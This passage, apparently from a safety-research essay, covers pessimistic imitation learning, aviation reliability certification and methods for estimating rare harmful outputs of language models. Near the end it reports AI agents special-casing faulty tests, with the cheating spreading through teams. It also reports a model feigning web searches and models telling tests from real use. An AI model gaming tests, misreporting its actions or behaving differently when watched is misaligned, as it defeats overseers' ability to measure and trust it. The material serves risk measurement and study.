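The proposed repair is to change the imitator so that it never gives an action more probability than the human does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such an imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the human to act. In this invented example, three equally plausible models predict a teacher's next move:

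| | Praise | Hint | Silence | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 50% | 48% | 2% | – |
| Model 3 | 70% | 29% | 1% | – |
| Average (ordinary Bayesian imitator) | 60% | 39% | 1% | – |
| Minimum (pessimistic imitator) | 50% | 29% | 0% | 21% |

If Model 1 is correct, the human is never silent. An optimizer could amplify the 1% probability of silence in the average, but it can't do this with the minimum, which is zero.

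A number α determines the set of plausible models. A model stays in the set if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models at least as likely as it, including itself. If the correct model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever leaves the set is at most α/w.

If the correct model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator's probability l(a) for each action is at most the human's probability h(a). A policy with an amplification cap of m relative to the imitator then satisfies π(a) ≤ m × l(a) ≤ m × h(a), so the event bound holds with the human's base rate. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL. Since KL(π‖l) is at least KL(π‖h), any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the human.

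Suppose the human would cause a catastrophe once in 100 million decisions, m is 100, and α/w is one in a million. The total risk for a single decision is then at most about two in a million, half from amplification and half from the chance of having discarded the correct model. The human's own errors when asked for help add at most another one in 100 million.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that an event that is unlikely enough when the human acts throughout stays unlikely when the imitator acts, however bad the event is. They argue that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people keep devastating events rare. Their bound shrinks only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability when the human acts, so it gives little reassurance about events that are merely rare.

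### What the repair costs

The obvious cost is the human's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the probability of asking for help, cubed and summed over all time, has a finite expected value. Requests must therefore become less frequent, but the guarantee is very loose. The sum is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

If the correct model starts with a weight w of one in 1,000 and α/w is one in a million, α is 10⁻⁹. With only two possible actions, the formula would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for about 5 × 10³¹ steps. Reducing α by a factor of ten would make the guarantee ten times safer, but it would multiply that number of steps by 1,000.

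In a small simulation, the imitator learned from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent's choices, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, far below the formula's limit of more than 10⁵⁰ requests for this simulation. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the travel agent handled about 4% of the recommendations. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none ever did.

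The simulation had the important advantage that the correct model was among those considered. The proofs also require this, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say is often unrealistic for human demonstrators. Designers also have to estimate w to choose α, and nobody has a general way to estimate it. Asking for help must also be safe, which it may not be for a car at high speed.

No practical version exists for large language models. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Networks trained on the same text could all give too much probability to the same simple behaviour, so the minimum across them would also be too high. Even a perfect version would limit how far the system could exceed human ability, because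 it rules out radically inhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

### Partial substitutes since 2025

Recent work has developed parts of the idea separately. The method that Kalai and colleagues use to combine generative models is the closest to taking a minimum. In its strictest setting, it accepts an output in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives it. They tested a version that needs two of its three models to be safe, with a third model whose images contained a hidden credit card number. The method returned none of those images in 30 prompts, but 30 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four.

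The method is harder to apply to long text because two safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between the models may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the method would abstain almost every time. They suggest it suits short, tightly specified answers better, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

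*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor what to do when a situation is too far from those it has asked about before, and otherwise acts alone. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The agent decides when to ask using a measure of distance instead of disagreement between models, so the method depends on how well that measure identifies new situations. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that a capable mentor can be too expensive or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act.

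*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention from the method of Kalai and colleagues. If every attempt fails, its algorithm chooses one of the rejected answers. This makes the system more useful, and the paper reports that it was also safer in tests where some of the models were malicious. But its proof assumes that these forced answers add negligible risk, which requires the models to overlap substantially or the system to make many attempts. If the chance of accepting an answer is 1% per attempt, ten attempts all fail 90% of the time. The system would then usually return an answer it had rejected, in situations where the pessimistic imitator would ask a human.

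## Aircraft software and failure rates too small to test

Even if an imitator were perfect, someone would still have to establish the rate at which the people it imitates cause catastrophes. The acceptance condition, mNε ≤ R, gives the largest tolerable rate but does not show that the actual rate is lower. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, when British officials began assigning probabilities to failures on Concorde.

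### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. On large airliners, such a condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this at a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is higher for milder failures, at about 10⁻⁷ for one that could kill or seriously injure a few people and about 10⁻⁵ for one that causes physical distress and possibly injuries.

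The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from some rough arithmetic by the British regulators:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They blamed aircraft systems for about 10% of these, so they wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

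The tolerance therefore started from the accident rate that people already accepted. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even a system failing at the tolerated rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In the terms used here, N is about 100 million flight hours and R is about 10% for each system.

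Meeting the probability limit is not enough for certification. The FAA assumes that any single part may fail, however reliable it is, and requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers therefore build systems in which only a combination of failures can cause a catastrophe. If a hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time and an independent second fault occurs once per million flight hours, the two coincide about once per billion flight hours.

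### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose that n independent trials produce no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate p were higher than 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p, a result called the *rule of three*. A thousand trials without a failure, for example, show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

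Confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running the same software would need over 340 years. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours, and fixing the fault would create a new program with no test record.

Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

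Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see it do so for a billion hours.

Faster testing helps with systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time falls to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that computers have since become fast enough for much longer simulated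 tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

### Debugging and backup versions

One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how much debugging has already reduced the failure rate. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Debugging slows down because the most frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

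Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing in a given hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, this probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

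The evidence is against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Testing also cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that matter, because joint failures are as rare as the system failures that the testers were trying to measure.

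The same problem arises when developers add an automated monitor to an AI system. A monitor that misses one catastrophic action in 1,000 cuts the risk a thousandfold only if selection does not favour the actions it misses.

### How regulators certify software anyway

Aviation regulators mostly assess how developers built the software. The current standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, Level A, and 26 for Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Developers must show, for example, that they checked the requirements and can trace them through to the code. They do not have to demonstrate a failure rate, because the standard's drafters concluded that no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required a very low failure probability but accepted other, insufficient evidence because nobody could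 prove that the software met it.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, later gave an explanation of why this might work. Careful development is evidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and software without such faults never fails dangerously. Let f be the probability that it has none, and let p be its chance of failing on each flight if it does have one. Then

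P(no failure in n flights) = f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If f is 99%, the total risk is at most 1%, whether the aircraft type makes a million flights or a billion. Testing alone could not support this conclusion, since flight tests might include only about 1,000 flights.

Experience in service can then reduce the remaining doubt. At first, regulators need confidence only in the next few months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they provide evidence about a larger fleet over the following months. If f is 99%, the chance of a failure in the next period, when it is as long as all the operation without failure so far, is at most about 0.25% whatever p is, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior opinion.

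Salako (2025) extends this method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case predictions from sets of possible prior beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the same principle to the staged deployment of self-driving cars, with early limits on exposure while evidence accumulates.

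The method depends heavily on the value of f. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers or by counting how many approved systems had never shown a relevant failure. Counting requires a long record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding in the next. Ten successes give a 92% chance, and a 99.99% chance requires about 10,000 successes.

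Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises conservative confidence in the car's safety from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More testing in the earlier setting cannot raise confidence much further, because it has reached a ceiling that depends on the prior assumptions.

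For AI, the larger difficulty is that nobody can claim that a network trained on human behaviour has no dangerous faults, because humans have them. The nearest equivalent to such a claim is what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an inability argument, which aims to show that a system cannot cause the harm. It can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that developers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Being 99% sure that a system cannot cause a catastrophe still leaves a risk of up to 1%. If the tolerated risk is one in 10,000, other evidence has to lower that upper limit by a factor of 100.

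### The same sum for an AI system

Suppose an AI system has an amplification cap of 100 and makes a billion decisions a year, and that people will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. The base rate must then satisfy

ε ≤ R/(mN) = 10⁻⁴/(100 × 10⁹) = 10⁻¹⁵.

By the rule of three, confirming this by testing would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials of the base distribution without a failure. These would take 95 years at a million trials a second and cost $300 billion at a hundredth of a cent each, not counting the cost of checking whether each output would have caused a catastrophe. The Bayesian formula for an observer with no prior opinion gives about 10¹⁵ trials, which is also impractical.

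Here is how the answer changes with the inputs:

| Case | m | N per year | R per year | Largest ε | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pure imitation | 1 | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Higher tolerance | 100 | 10⁹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Few dangerous decisions | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Small, cautious system | 2 | 1,000 | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |

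The number of trials is 3mN/R, so a tenfold change in m, N or R changes it tenfold. The test must be 3m/R times as large as a year's deployment, or three million times in the starting case. This ratio does not depend on N, so a lightly used system needs fewer trials but the same number of years' worth of its own use.

N counts only decisions that could cause a catastrophe, so if access controls reliably limited those decisions to 1,000 a year, three billion clean trials would be enough. Software that can run in parallel could conceivably complete that many, but every trial would have to realistically reproduce one of the dangerous decisions.

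Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend designing the surroundings of conventional software so that the program doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

Testing the constrained policy directly would take 3 × 10¹³ trials in the starting case, a hundredth as many as testing the base distribution. The event bound therefore makes the problem harder if testing is the only source of evidence. It is more useful if there is already other evidence about human behaviour, if testing the constrained policy would be dangerous, or if developers want one measurement of the base distribution to cover many proxies.

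Aviation offers little help in estimating the human base rate, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate probabilities for mistakes by crews or maintenance workers. It relies instead on specialists' judgment and simulator tests. The true base rate could still be far below 10⁻¹⁵ for some harms. The calculation shows how hard it would be to confirm this by testing, but it does not show that the system is dangerous.

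### Proposed limits for frontier AI

A limit on an AI system's failure rate must specify whether it applies per operation or per hour. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proposes an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operation for high-impact systems. This resembles the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but at that limit a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically about 31 times a year. To match the aviation standard, it would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per decision. The paper assumes that society will demand near-perfect reliability, and does not derive its figure from the size of any particular harm.

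Governments and developers have generally been less specific. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the safety commitments that 16 developers made at the Seoul AI summit call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods without specifying them.

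*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers more often set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, not how often harm will result. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It sets thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario. To derive R from such a threshold, someone would also have to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how much risk is acceptable.

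Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of making such estimates. One traces particular scenarios from hazard to harm and estimates how likely and severe each would be. The other uses a Bayesian network, a model of how each event changes the probability of the next, to help set risk thresholds. They also describe an adaptation of nuclear-style risk assessment that reports bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

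They are cautious about all such estimates. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to recognize. Experts also disagree about both the scenarios and their probabilities, and adding up the risks of listed scenarios leaves out the ones nobody thought of. These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate of risk but weaker reasons not to set R, since people can decide what risk they would accept before anyone knows whether a system meets that limit.

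Some engineers oppose assigning probabilities to design faults because, as Littlewood and Strigini report, they think it wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any claim that one set of practices is safer than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen, so probability is the natural way to argue about it. They consider it useful to learn from the calculation that nobody can be confident in a system before deployment. They think authorities should then either keep the system out of use or openly accept a less demanding limit, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

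Another objection is that some risks are intolerable at any probability. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of setting an acceptable level of risk. A ban works for an activity that people can identify and stop, such as connecting an AI system to a particular weapon. It is harder to apply to a useful system that might cause a catastrophe by accident. Setting R to zero would rule out both that system and human operators, unless the operators' rate of catastrophe were exactly zero.

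## Measured rates of rare harmful outputs in language models

A language model is easier to test than an aircraft or a person because researchers can ask it the same question 10,000 times, reset it after each answer and, if they have its weights, calculate the probability of any particular reply. Developers who use one as the base distribution can therefore try to measure its rate of harmful replies directly. This rate differs from the ε of the event bound because most harmful replies do not cause a catastrophe.

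Simple counting works only for fairly common events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate near 10⁻⁵ reliably takes about a million samples, nearly all of which provide little information. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer samples.

### Making rare outputs common

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple version of the problem. They fed random text to small language models with one, two or four layers and measured how often each model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. The text came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to find the true rates, then chose tokens with rates between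 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for simple counting to find most of these tokens even once.

Their first approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the alteration. Each occurrence counts as

(probability of the input under the original distribution) / (its probability under the altered one).

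Suppose the rare output appears 50 times in 500 draws from an altered input distribution, always on inputs that the alteration made 1,000 times as common. Each occurrence then counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated rate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary draws would have a 95% chance of not producing the output.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an example of it. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before choosing a token) on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would take values that produce that output. The best version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

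Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by activation extrapolation. A simpler version of activation extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if its digits behave like random ones.

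They also acknowledge that these tests are far from real concerns, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Errors in the estimates

An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes the event bound look safer than it is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that this affects which method looks best. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a formula based on r, the true rate divided by the estimate:

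penalty = r − ln(r) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment requires knowing the true rates. Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

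They also tested a new method that works in stages. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. For example, keeping the closest tenth at each of eight stages would give an estimate of 10⁻⁸.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It generally scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Activation extrapolation may be the better choice for checking whether mNε is below R, because it tends to overestimate.

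The true rates in the benchmark are uncertain too. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method", partly because some activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured full replies from larger models. They gave five open-weight chatbots 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

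| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single reply used the most likely token at each step, while the 10,000 replies were random samples. A standard safety test with one reply per request would have missed most of the requests that can produce harm.

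Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests to a safe model would appear to produce at least one harmful reply in 10,000. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false alarms are rarer than this, at least for that model's replies. But with any judge, a measured rate below the judge's error rate means little.

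Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the replies. They altered each model to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each reply by how much less likely it was under the original model. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

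They could not check much lower rates this way, because an event with a rate of 10⁻⁴ occurs only about once in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a single request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its estimate will usually be too low if the original model has a type of harmful reply that the altered model hardly ever produces.

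### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a harmful reply its elicitation probability. They forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a large deployment:

1. Draw a few hundred queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
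2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has about an e⁻¹² chance of eliciting a harmful output, or six in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about an e⁻⁹ chance, or one in 8,000. If the exponent follows a straight line on a log-log plot against the number of queries, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by three-quarters. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then produce harm about once in 850 attempts, and the riskiest in a million about 2% of the time.

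To test the method on Claude models, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes much less compute than sampling replies. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

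The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the tested queries instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The largest deployments in these tests had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million. Ten points from the smaller set also cannot reveal a separate kind of query that always produces harm but makes up only one in ten million queries. Jones and colleagues drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not test what happens when users start asking different things.

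### What a rate of one in 10,000 guarantees

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one query in 10,000, and a developer uses best-of-n sampling with 100 replies per query. The cap is 100, so the probability of a harmful reply is at most 1% per query. Over a million queries,

mNε = 100 × 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 10,000.

This bound is useless as a limit on the probability of at least one harmful reply, but it still limits the expected number of harmful replies under selection to 10,000. The model would produce about 100 without selection, so a tighter cap would not solve the problem.

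To keep the risk at or below 1%, the measured rate would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁰. That is a million times lower than the rate in the example and ten times lower than that of the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

The example is too pessimistic for ordinary use, since Angell and colleagues measured replies to harmful requests. If only one query in 10,000 is such a request and the rest never produce harm, the rate per query falls to 10⁻⁸ and mNε is exactly 1, which still guarantees nothing.

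Measuring the harmful-output rate of each query separately can tighten the bound, because no query's rate can exceed 100%. If h(x) is the rate for query x and m is the cap, the overall rate after selection is at most the average over queries of the smaller of m × h(x) and 1. Suppose one query in 10,000 always gets a harmful reply and the rest never do. The overall rate is 10⁻⁴, and selection cannot raise it, whatever the cap. If every query instead has a rate of 10⁻⁴, a cap of 100 allows the overall rate to reach 1%. The overall rate before selection is the same in both cases, but the methods of Angell and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues could distinguish them.

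### Queries that differ from the test

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model produces harmful output. Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For Phi-4, a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated harmful output rate of 5 × 10⁻¹². The riskiest rewording's rate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. If people used all 26 wordings equally often, the average rate would be at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the rate for the original.

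The remedy is to measure the rates for many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest rates among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so the two groups almost certainly contained different versions of the same requests. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method works on new wordings than that it works on new topics.

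A version of the event bound limits how far a measured rate can rise when the queries change. If no query is more than K times as common in use as it was in testing, the rate in use is at most K times the measured rate ε. With an amplification cap of m as well, the limit is mKε. However, K can be enormous. Suppose a model causes harm only when the query contains a certain 20-digit code. Random digits would trigger it on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, but someone who knows the code could trigger it every time.

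Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible query some probability. The aim is to catch a model that behaves well only when its input suggests it is in training. Such a model might misbehave on a few queries in a broad distribution, and a good estimation method could detect this without finding those queries. But K would be huge for such a distribution, so the measured rate would have to be extraordinarily low to guarantee anything.

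Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much measured rates depend on the choice of test queries. Their method needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. It uses a second model to help generate artificial prompts, then moves in stages towards prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimated rates varied substantially with the choice of second model. Eshra and colleagues say the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not show how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

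### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

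Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An error of that size in ε would make the event bound wrong by the same factor. The researchers traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked, and they think they can fix these differences.

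Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Using real conversations also makes the test harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model recognized 99% of tests and misbehaved only in conversations it classified as real use, its measured rate of misbehavior would be about a hundredth of the real rate. These classifications do not prove that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in tests.

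The simulation method usually misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The proposed remedy is to oversample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

### Agents that see each other cheat

Some of a system's inputs come from other AI systems, whose behaviour may be hard to predict. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to special-case the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna special-cased the tests in 7% of cases when they worked alone.

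Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of each other's code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty team record without the sentence. In a cleaner test that kept the team instructions the same and added one accepted cheat to the record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

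Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

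The models' weights were the same throughout, so a rate measured on single agents was accurate only for agents working alone. A team's base rate has to be measured on teams, including teams in which something has already gone wrong. Otherwise, one agent's failure can put the others in a situation the test never covered, much as a trading agent can drift into holdings its base policy never reaches.

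These experiments involved a fairly common kind of cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show that a one-in-a-billion behaviour would spread in the same way. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though by the rule of three this rules out only cheating rates above about 3.5%.

### From a harmful reply to a catastrophe

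These rates measure what a model writes or does in a test, not harm in the world. Jones and colleagues counted some replies as useful if they contained a particular keyword, but a reply can contain the keyword and still be useless. The definition of failure can also change the rate considerably. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. The expected number of failures is the rate under the chosen definition times the number of queries, so a broad definition can produce an alarming total that is mostly gibberish.

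To connect the two rates, let h be the share of replies that a judge calls harmful. Let k₁ be the probability that one of these leads to a catastrophe, and k₂ the probability that any other reply does. The base rate of catastrophe per query is then

ε = h × k₁ + (1 − h) × k₂.

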